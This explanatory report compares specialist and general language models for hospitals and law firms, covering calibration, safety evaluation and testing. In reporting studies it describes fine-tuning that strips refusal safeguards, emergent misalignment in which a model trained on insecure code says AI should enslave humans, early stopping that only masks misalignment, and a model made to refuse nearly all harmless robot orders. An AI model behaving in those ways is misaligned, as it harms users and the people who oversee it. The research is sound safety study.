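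Mostly the same components were useful in both models, which suggests that medical training hadn't moved or erased the relevant knowledge. The researchers then adjusted the $w_j$ values using 1,200 separate examples, leaving the rest of the network fixed. UltraMedical's score rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, mostly because it called fewer ordinary terms jargon. The same procedure lowered the parent's score by one point. In UltraMedical, the adjustment almost completely removed two components that pushed strongly towards the answer "jargon", and the model then classified "tablet" and "addiction" as ordinary words. Both components had been among the most useful for choosing definitions.

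Medical training seems to have given existing parts of the network too much influence, at least on this task. That would be easier to fix than lost knowledge. But the adjustment closed only about half of the gap with the parent model, and the method doesn't account for a component's effects through later components.

The labels are also a problem. All the terms came from a list that experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun used a program to label a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to an everyday dictionary meaning. Some of UltraMedical's 367 false alarms may therefore be reasonable answers. This problem affects the calibration result for definitions less, because the correct answers came from a standard medical vocabulary.

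### Does specialist training add to the problem?

So far, the evidence that domain tuning adds miscalibration beyond ordinary instruction tuning is limited. UltraMedical and its parent are only one pair of models. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the medical content from that of UltraMedical's training method. They tried to train their own version under controlled conditions, but it wasn't good enough to use.

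*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error of 44.28% for a medical version of LLaVA on questions about medical images, compared with 27.68% for Molmo, a general model of similar size. The study suggests that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may be the reason. But the medical model wasn't fine-tuned from Molmo, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

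The specialists also have trouble with missing information, as OpenBioLLM-70B does on LongHealth, but this related failure doesn't show whether their confidence scores are worse. Specialist training can also help, as it did when KMed got better at expressing uncertainty. A direct test would give one copy of a parent model medical SFT and another copy the same amount of general SFT, then compare their calibration on the same medical questions. Without such a test, it's hard to say whether medical text is any worse for calibration than other text.

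### Training that limits overconfidence

Developers can change the target that the model learns from. Label smoothing takes a small share $\beta$ of the probability away from the desired answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ options. The target for the desired answer becomes

$$1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and four options, the target probability for the answer is 0.925. A model that assigns the answer a probability of 0.99 now has a higher loss than one that assigns it 0.925, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. In practice, the options are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so the target is very close to 0.9.

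Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing on three public sets of general instructions. On one set, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B, while accuracy changed by less than half a point. It helped much less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The researchers argue that small models with large vocabularies have difficulty concentrating probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

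Wang and colleagues apply smoothing or a similar penalty only to examples the model already seems to know, judging by their loss. Across the tasks they tested, this cut Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without making the model less accurate. One of those tasks used medical exam questions, which makes the method promising for specialist models.

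### Correcting confidence after training

A hospital that has already bought a model can adjust its confidence scores using cases with known answers. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score $z_k$ for each option by one number, $T$, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even but leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the model gives the same answers as before. Mariya chose $T$ using half the questions and tested it on the other half. For Qwen on the English exam, the best value was about 8.7, which would turn 99% confidence into roughly 39% if the other three options were equally likely. ECE fell from 0.388 to 0.068.

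The corrected scores were useful for Qwen because its more confident answers were more often right. When it answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. The other model in the study, an Arabic-adapted version of Llama 2 called Jais, had an even lower ECE of 0.042 after correction. But most of its corrected scores were close to what guessing would give, and they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, warn of the same problem with Platt scaling, a similar correction that fits two numbers instead of one.

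Mariya also tried conformal prediction, which gives the user a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses questions with known answers to set a probability threshold for including an option, so that the set contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. With a target of 90%, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for about 90% of the English questions. But they held 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter of them held all four. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

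Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest an even simpler method for users: copying a model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct. This lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average compared with asking about the answer as the model's own.

### Teaching a model to state its uncertainty

Fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate if it trains the model on how often its answers are right. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question several times. If a model gave the same answer in eight of ten attempts, for example, they looked up how often answers repeated that consistently were right and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. The lookup mattered because the models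 often repeated the same wrong answer. Without it, expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05.

The training covered academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, but no dedicated medical or legal tests. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on three new tests. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

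| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal questions (LegalBench) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The benefit carried over to medicine and law, and training on both tasks helped more than training on one. The model also became better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones on all three tests, including the one where its expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Its accuracy hardly changed, which we would expect because it learned from its own answers rather than the correct ones. Training it only to compare questions didn't help it state confidence.

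None of these methods can do much if a model can barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trains MedGemma-4B and a general vision-language model to state their confidence in answers about medical images. On the hardest test, where the models were right only 20% to 24% of the time before this training, no method based on stated confidence could reliably separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

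## Can narrow training weaken truthfulness and safeguards outside the domain?

Narrow training can weaken both truthfulness and safeguards, but how much depends largely on the data. With ordinary medical, legal or financial data, results range from no clear change to a substantial drop in refusals of harmful requests. The most alarming results, in which models became deceptive or hostile on unrelated subjects, come from training on data that researchers chose because it was harmful.

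### Safeguards are learned too

A model that has only been pretrained may answer a request for help with fraud as readily as any other request. Developers later train it to refuse such requests, using example refusals and human rankings of its answers. They also try to make it more truthful than its pretraining text, which contains many popular myths. Further training can cause the model to lose both its refusals and its truthfulness, as it can other abilities. Medical training data, for example, rarely contain the harmful requests that would reveal the damage.

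Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without malicious intent. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave them 330 harmful instructions of kinds that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 then rated how far each answer complied. Training on deliberately harmful examples largely removed the safeguards. Training on popular collections of harmless instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened them, but less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

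Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the harmless-data experiment with small Llama and Mistral models. After fine-tuning on either Dolly or Alpaca, both models complied with more of the 440 unsafe requests than before. The size of the increase varied by chance. Llama models given the same training on Dolly complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, so a single training run is not a reliable measure of the increase.

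Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage, so the harm seems to come from unfamiliar answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. This fits the idea that a model forgets less when it learns from text it might have written itself.

### Do medical models comply with more harmful requests?

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as asking for help hiding a diagnostic error. Medical models including Meditron, Clinical-Camel and Med42 complied with them more readily than the chat versions of Llama 2, which had been through Meta's safety training.

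These medical models started from base versions of Llama and Llama 2, which had no safety training to lose, so this doesn't show that medical training removed any safeguards. The result still matters to hospitals, because a model without safeguards is risky whatever the reason. The gap was also fairly easy to narrow. When Han and colleagues trained three medical models on 900 harmful medical requests paired with refusals, the models complied less with both medical and general harmful requests, and their medical scores held up.

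A more recent study, Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), comes closer to a matched comparison. It had models direct a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics. Across 14 pairs of medical models and their general counterparts, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average. That difference could easily be chance, and only seven of the 14 medical models were safer.

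Whether the medical models were safer than their general counterparts varied by model family. UltraMedical was safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The small MedGemma was less safe than Gemma 3, and the large one was safer. Most of these medical models were built on Llama, and every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60%, so many of the general models already had few safeguards that medical training could weaken in this setting.

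The choice of general model made a much bigger difference. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Newer and larger downloadable models tended to be safer.

Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The reminder lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the small MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%, which would make the robot useless.

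### Ordinary medical, legal and financial data

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper's own method, which protects the internal patterns associated with refusing, preserved more refusals but gave slightly lower medical scores.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found smaller losses across three fields. The training data included medical exam questions, contract clauses and financial questions, and each result is an average of three training runs. The models were tested on 200 harmful requests and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability a model gives to the true answers. The table shows both results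 as percentages.

| Model and training data | TruthfulQA score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, before tuning | 53.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemma, medical | 46.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemma, legal | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemma, financial | 47.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before tuning | 43.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama, medical | 40.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama, legal | 45.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama, financial | 45.6 | 11.2 |

Llama and Gemma both refused fewer requests after every kind of training, but most of the changes were small. Medical data did the most harm. Legal and financial training made Llama slightly more truthful, while Gemma's truthfulness score fell 5.6 points after financial training, so a result for one model may not apply to another. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before tuning.

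Llama failed to refuse 10.2% of harmful requests after legal training, not the 70% reported in an earlier version of the study. The earlier figure was too high because the scoring program recognized only straight apostrophes, and Llama often wrote its refusals with curly ones. The program also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the answer is useless, so the figures in the table don't measure actual harm.

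Paramkusham also tested flawed training data by inserting misleading statements into about 60% of the examples. This changed TruthfulQA scores by no more than a point compared with clean data, and had no consistent effect on refusals. The result is only partly reassuring about careless data, because the misleading statements were mostly in the questions, and nearly all the answers the models learned from were still correct.

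### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on harmful answers can affect its behaviour well beyond the subject of those answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it could claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

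According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026), GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before training. The rate was only about 6% on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The apparent purpose of the code matters too. The team's original paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for teaching security. The model may therefore learn from the intent the examples imply as well as from the code. If so, a company that trains a model on vulnerable code to find flaws may be less likely to see the effect than one that trains it to hide them.

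### How common is it, and does stopping earlier help?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They used LoRA to train each model for one pass on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained another copy on secure code. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from the effects of fine-tuning in general.

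To measure alignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. They also used TruthfulQA and other existing tests. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o as percentages, where higher is better.

| Test | Before tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
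| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Alignment | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it much less truthful but barely affected its refusals, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem. Training it on secure code did almost no harm and improved its TruthfulQA score, but some of the open models became less aligned after training on secure code.

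The open models were less prone to emergent misalignment. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. Truthfulness fell more often than alignment did. The researchers also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and the table compares the two kinds of training. The last two rows count the cases in which stopping earlier, once the model had made at least 90% of its training progress, would have avoided a significant loss.

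| Result | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fell | 7 runs (28%) | All 12 models |
| TruthfulQA score fell | 13 runs (about half) | 7 of 12 models |
| Alignment loss avoidable | 5 of 7 runs | None |
| Truthfulness loss avoidable | 11 of 13 runs | 4 of 7 models |

Schreiber and Goldstein give the last figure as four of six because they leave out a model that had no safe stopping point.

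Larger models tended to degrade more. The correlation between size and loss of alignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice, and the correlation between size and loss of truthfulness after medical training was 0.72. The result for code depends heavily on a few models with around 200 billion weights or more, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Training on medical advice lowered alignment even in a model with 4 billion weights.

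The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment results from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task, and that it can be avoided. The code experiments support this fairly well. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its alignment fell significantly. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

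The medical experiments support the conclusion only for truthfulness. Alignment fell early in medical training, on average after 39% of the progress, probably because giving reckless advice about patients is close to what the alignment test measures. When the task itself is harmful, a model can't learn it without the harm, even if training stops earlier.

The researchers also used a weak standard for "safe", counting a stopping point as safe if the difference between the two copies wasn't statistically significant. That doesn't prove there was no difference. In Qwen3-235B, stopping early seems to have hidden much of the misalignment rather than prevented it. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained one (52% to 53%).

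### Which results apply to a hospital or law firm?

For a hospital that trains a model on answers its doctors have checked, or a law firm that uses well-drafted contracts, the results for secure code and for ordinary medical, legal and financial data are much better guides than the experiments with insecure code or reckless advice. They suggest that the model could refuse somewhat less often and score a few points lower on truthfulness, or show no measurable change, but they give little reason to expect it to become hostile.

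The risk from carelessly collected data is harder to judge. A hospital's archive might contain outdated doses or dangerous advice that nobody noticed, and a model trained on it would learn these as correct answers. The reckless advice in the experiments was deliberately bad and filled the whole dataset, so the results don't show how many accidental errors a model can learn from before its behaviour changes outside the domain.

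### Restoring safeguards

Developers can add safety training specific to the field. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model directly on written safety policies, which a hospital or bank may have even if it lacks examples of refusals. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this improved safety in medicine, law and finance while largely preserving ability in those fields.

Another method needs no further training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in the parent model, then edit the specialist's weights to strengthen that pattern. Medical, legal and financial models then generally refused more harmful requests, while their specialist skills and how often they refused harmless requests changed little. But the researchers didn't compare the repaired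 models with their parents, so it isn't clear whether the method restored all the lost safeguards.

Adding safety data to specialist training can also make a model less safe. When Paramkusham added it to Gemma's medical training data, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by another 45 percentage points. The added examples came from a public collection of answers that people had preferred, and most were helpful replies rather than refusals. Training on that collection alone raised Gemma's failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

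## When is a specialist the safer choice, and how should it be tested before use?

A specialist is most likely to be the safer choice when it has one fixed job, many checked examples to train on, and information that general models were not trained on. A hospital or law firm that can't send its data outside may also need a specialist, even one that is no more accurate than a frontier model. For open-ended questions, a current general model with retrieval is usually the better starting point. In either case, buyers should test the system on their own recent cases and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

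### Predicting what will happen to patients

The strongest case for specialization comes from a study at NYU Langone, the hospital system that supplied the clinical queries for the *Nature Medicine* study. The two studies share a senior researcher, Eric Oermann. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. They fine-tuned the models to predict five things from a patient's notes: whether the patient would return within 30 days, whether they would die in hospital, how long they would stay, how much chronic illness they had, and whether the insurer would reject the claim.

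Jiang, Chen and colleagues measured the results with AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so guessing scores 50%. All the test notes came from 2024, after the training data ended. The table shows averages for the five tasks from the revised version of their study (2026).

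| Model | Trained on the hospital's notes | Fine-tuned on the five tasks | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion weights | Yes | Yes | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | No | Yes, with LoRA | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion weights | No | No | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | No | Yes | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 59.5 |

Lang1's lead of almost 13 points over DeepSeek-R1 combines two advantages, because Lang1 had seen both the notes and the outcomes and DeepSeek-R1 had seen neither. A general model with 70 billion weights was less than five points behind Lang1 after fine-tuning on the same outcomes. The study also understates GPT-4o's ability, because the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and instead asked each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only eleven different risk scores. They didn't test a frontier model from 2026,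 or one given similar past cases to compare.

General models did worst on the predictions that depend most on local information. The best untuned model came within two points of Lang1 at predicting deaths in hospital, perhaps because medical journals describe the warning signs at length. It trailed by 23.7 points at predicting insurance denials. A better general model might not close that gap, because little on the public web would show which claims insurers tend to reject from a New York hospital.

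Throughout pretraining, Lang1 did little better than chance on the five tasks, although its reading comprehension improved steadily. It learned to predict outcomes only when the researchers trained it on labelled cases, but pretraining on the notes reduced the number of cases it needed. With 100 labelled examples of readmission, Lang1 beat a version of Llama trained on published biomedical text by 17.9 points.

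Lang1 was also well calibrated, unlike many of the fine-tuned models described earlier. The task may help, because patients with similar notes can have different outcomes. A model that gives every prediction a probability near 1 will therefore have a high loss even on its training data. Training on exam questions doesn't discourage certainty in this way, because each question always has the same answer.

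Lang1 wasn't built from a general model, so the study can't show what fine-tuning adds to or takes away from a chat model. It does suggest that this kind of work may not need a chat model, because Lang1's average was only slightly higher than that of NYUTron, a BERT model with 109 million weights that the same group had published in 2023. Lang1's main advantage was that one model could handle all five tasks, scoring an average of 0.4 points lower than five separate models. Training the version with 1 billion weights cost about $180,000 in computing, which a large hospital system could afford but a small clinic couldn't.

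### Sorting sentences in court rulings

A specialist can also do well without private data if the task is narrow and people have labelled enough examples. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort sentences from Texas criminal appeals into six categories: facts, issues, legal rules, analysis, conclusions and everything else. They fine-tuned two of the models on labelled sentences, using 2,585 for Llama-3-8B.

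| Model | How the researchers used it | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labelling every sentence a fact | 62.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instructions only | 65.4 |
| SaulLM-54B, a legal specialist | Step-by-step prompt | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Step-by-step prompt | 75.9 |
| LegalBERT | Fine-tuned on the task | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned on the task | 85.3 |

Fine-tuning Llama on the task raised its accuracy by more than nine points over its best prompt. General legal training was much less useful, since SaulLM did worse than Llama despite having almost seven times as many weights. Putting 100 examples in the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 67.2% to 53.9%, perhaps because the examples were generic legal sentences rather than sentences from Texas rulings.

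The study doesn't show that the tuned model beats a frontier model. The only commercial model it included, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.41% with all three kinds of prompt. Putting every sentence in the "everything else" category would give the same score, because 35 of the 647 test sentences belong there. The scoring program probably couldn't read Gemini's answers and gave them all that label. Wang and colleagues mention parsing problems as a possible cause. The tuned Llama's score may also be slightly too high, because it is the best of 36 combinations of training settings.

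Overall accuracy can hide a weakness that matters to the user. LegalBERT found only 32% of the sentences that stated a legal rule, but this barely affected its overall accuracy because such sentences made up 5% of the test. By the researchers' count, they make up 28% of the sentences in US Supreme Court opinions. A law firm that moved the model from Texas appeals to Supreme Court opinions could see the model's accuracy fall sharply, even if it recognized each kind of sentence as well as before.

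A large training set may still contain few examples of some categories. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared two small models that classify terrorist attacks. One was a general model fine-tuned on 170,623 incidents, and the other, ConfliBERT, had also been trained on a large collection of texts about conflict. They were almost equally good at recognizing bombings, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.96, but both struggled with hijackings because the training set contained only 613 of them. Giving each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing during training didn't solve the problem.

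### Keeping data on site

Privacy can justify a specialist that is only about as accurate as the alternatives. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that an organization could run on its own computers. It reads a patient's description of their symptoms, retrieves five summaries of health pages from Britain's National Health Service, and identifies the condition and the appropriate next step, such as going to an emergency department. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on 2,000 invented queries, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

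Retrieval provided most of the benefit for the largest version, which has 32 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model named the right condition for 38% of the test queries without retrieval and 54% with it. Fine-tuning raised the score with retrieval to 56%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers hadn't fine-tuned, scored 56% to 57% with the same retrieved pages. All three are now old models.

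Fine-tuning helped the smallest versions much more. Without it, they had trouble using the retrieved pages. A tuned model with 1.5 billion weights reached 53% and needs only about 3 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a laptop. But neither size was accurate enough to direct patients without supervision. Even the largest tuned version chose the right next step only 51% of the time.

*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) shows how much the choice can depend on the task. The study used 2,083 cases from a Boston hospital, with about 1,250 for training and 417 for testing. The table gives results, in percentages, for Mistral-7B fine-tuned with LoRA and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tuning or worked examples.

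| Task | Mistral-7B, before tuning | Mistral-7B, after tuning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level of urgency | 53.6 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Level of urgency, allowing some overestimates | 57.9 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Medical specialties for referral | 63.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Diagnoses | 61.2 | 67.1 | 74.4 |

Fine-tuning improved performance on every task, but the tuned model beat Claude on only two of the four measures. Its lead on referrals is weak evidence because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers using the patients' final diagnoses. The tuned model was trained on more than a thousand of those answers, while Claude had to choose specialties from the initial symptoms without seeing any reference answers.

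Both models did badly with the most urgent patients. Of the 33 who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, the tuned model identified eight and Claude none. Claude rated 30 of them one level too low and the other three two levels too low. Average accuracy would not have revealed this problem in either model.

Privacy doesn't always require a small specialist. NYU Langone has a private version of GPT, and an organization with enough hardware can run a large open model itself. An organization should include these options in its tests before paying for fine-tuning.

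### Retrieval, a tuned model for one step, or both

A frontier model with retrieval suits widely varied questions whose answers are in documents, but it fails when the search misses the right document. In the NHS system, the five retrieved pages included the correct one for only 76% of queries, so no model could reliably do better than that. Retrieving 30 pages would have raised the limit to 93%, but the model would have had much more text to read, which can also distract it. GPT-4o chose the right next step slightly less often with retrieved pages than without them (54% compared with 56%).

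Retrieval also can't easily supply a pattern that isn't written in any document. For example, a model fine-tuned on thousands of past hospital notes and the readmissions that followed can learn how the two are related. The hospital's guidelines won't contain that relationship, even if they cover when to discharge a patient.

A small model tuned for one step, like FinNLI's small classifier, works well if the software sends it only the kinds of input it has learned to handle. It can fail without warning when its inputs change. For example, a classifier that must give every court ruling one of six labels will also give one to a cooking recipe. Patients, laws and record-keeping also change, so its training examples go out of date.

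Some organizations could use both a specialist and a general model. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that hospitals develop models based on their own data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive tasks, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The simplest way is to set a fixed rule, such as having the tuned model predict readmissions and the general model handle everything else. If users can ask anything, the system needs a router, a program that decides which model should respond.

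Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, route single tokens between a specialist and its parent. They train a small network on places where the parent predicts the wrong next token and the specialist predicts the right one. As the system writes, this network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the next token needs the specialist. The system averages the estimate with earlier ones to avoid switching back and forth:

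$$m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + 0.5\,p_t$$

It uses the parent if $m_t$ is below 0.35, the specialist if it is above 0.65, and a mixture of their predictions in between. For instance, if the running average is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.9, $m_t$ is 0.55, so the specialist's prediction gets 55% of the weight.

The table shows average accuracy for Gemma-3-4B and a version tuned on school mathematics, in percent.

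| System | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Specialist | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Router for whole questions | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Router for single tokens | 56.1 | 61.4 |

Routing individual tokens kept the gain in mathematics and recovered the lost general ability, while using the specialist for only about a third of tokens. Routing whole questions barely helped, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers used a ready-made router without retraining it for this pair of models, while the token router had learned from this specialist's strengths. A hospital therefore shouldn't conclude from this result that whole-question routing can't work.

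Token routing needs both models' probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it usually won't work with a frontier model that a hospital reaches over the internet. The hospital would instead have to route each whole question to one model or pass the specialist's answer to the general model, as Tang and colleagues did with meal descriptions. Ki and colleagues tested models with only 4 and 8 billion weights, and their general tests were multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense. Their results don't show whether routing preserves calibration or the ability to decline a question.

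Routing also adds a new kind of failure. A question that mixes a drug dose with an insurance problem may not fit either model, and the router may send it to the wrong one with high confidence. Testing should therefore cover the whole system as well as the separate models.

### Testing on local cases

Before testing, the buyer should write down the task, the errors that would cause the most harm, and the result that would justify using the specialist. A buyer who decides these after seeing the results can easily pick whichever measure favours the product they prefer.

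The test cases should come from the organization's own recent work, ideally dated after every model's training data ends. Meher similarly trained on attacks before 2017 and tested on later ones, because a user needs to know how the model will handle new events. Taking consecutive cases keeps the mix realistic. The organization can add a separate set of rare but dangerous cases, since a few hundred consecutive ones may include almost none.

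People who know the field should check the reference answers before any model is tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that 19.4% of the original human labels in their Texas data were wrong. With that many errors, a difference of two or three points between models may mean little.

The test should compare at least three models: the specialist, its parent and a current generalist. If the specialist product uses retrieval, the other two should get the same documents. Testers should try the same number of prompts for each model, using cases that aren't part of the final test. In Jeong and colleagues' study, uneven prompting was enough to turn mostly ties and losses into wins for the specialists. Testers should also read a sample of raw answers, which would quickly expose a problem like Gemini's 5.41%.

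Besides measuring accuracy on ordinary questions, the buyer should remove essential information from some cases and add questions outside the specialist's field. The buyer should then count how often each model declines to answer or asks for what it needs, on these and on questions it could have answered. A test without incomplete records would miss a weakness like OpenBioLLM-70B's trouble with missing information.

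Measuring calibration takes many cases. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, its accuracy on a sample of 100 such answers will typically differ from 90% by about three points by chance. If the model's confidence is consistently too high, recalibrating it on separate cases may correct this.

Clinicians or lawyers who judge open-ended answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. Before relying on the better-scoring model, the organization can also run it in the background for a few weeks and compare its answers with what staff decided. This can reveal problems with incoming data that a prepared test set wouldn't contain.

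### How many cases are enough?

When two models answer the same questions, the cases that both get right or both get wrong can't show which is better. Only the others matter. If the generalist alone is right in $b$ cases and the specialist alone is right in $c$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the generalist alone is right in 90 and the specialist alone in 60. The generalist's accuracy is three percentage points higher, and

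$$z = \frac{90-60}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 2.4$$

If the models were equally good, each of the 150 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and $z$ would be above 2 or below −2 less than 5% of the time. The generalist's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck.

With 200 cases in the same proportions, the counts would be 18 and 12, and $z$ would be $6/\sqrt{30} \approx 1.1$. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the test would be inconclusive even though the gap is still three points. At these proportions, the buyer would need about 650 cases to get a clear result.

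Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. In the emergency-department study, the tuned Mistral chose the exact level of urgency correctly for about 13 more patients than Claude did. With that difference, $z$ would reach 2 only if there were at most about 42 patients for whom just one of the models was right. That is unlikely, because each model was wrong about more than a third of the 417 patients.

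The difference on the most urgent patients is more convincing, although it involves only 33 people. The tuned model correctly identified eight of them and Claude identified none. If the two models were equally good at this task, all eight would favour the same model by chance only once in 128 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and a model can find more urgent patients by calling more patients urgent, so a hospital would have to count the false alarms as well.

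Statistics also don't measure how serious each error is. If the 60 cases that only the specialist got right include most of the strokes, the hospital may prefer it despite its lower accuracy, so someone should read all 150 disagreements. Finding no dangerous errors in a small test is only weak evidence that a model is safe. If it makes none in 200 cases, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as about 1.5%.

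### When the model changes

The organization should repeat the test after any change that could affect the answers, including a new parent model, more fine-tuning, a different prompt or an updated document collection. If a hospital uses a model over the internet, the supplier can change it, so the contract should require notice and, if possible, let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. The test should include a fixed set of private cases for comparing versions, as well as new cases that reflect current work.

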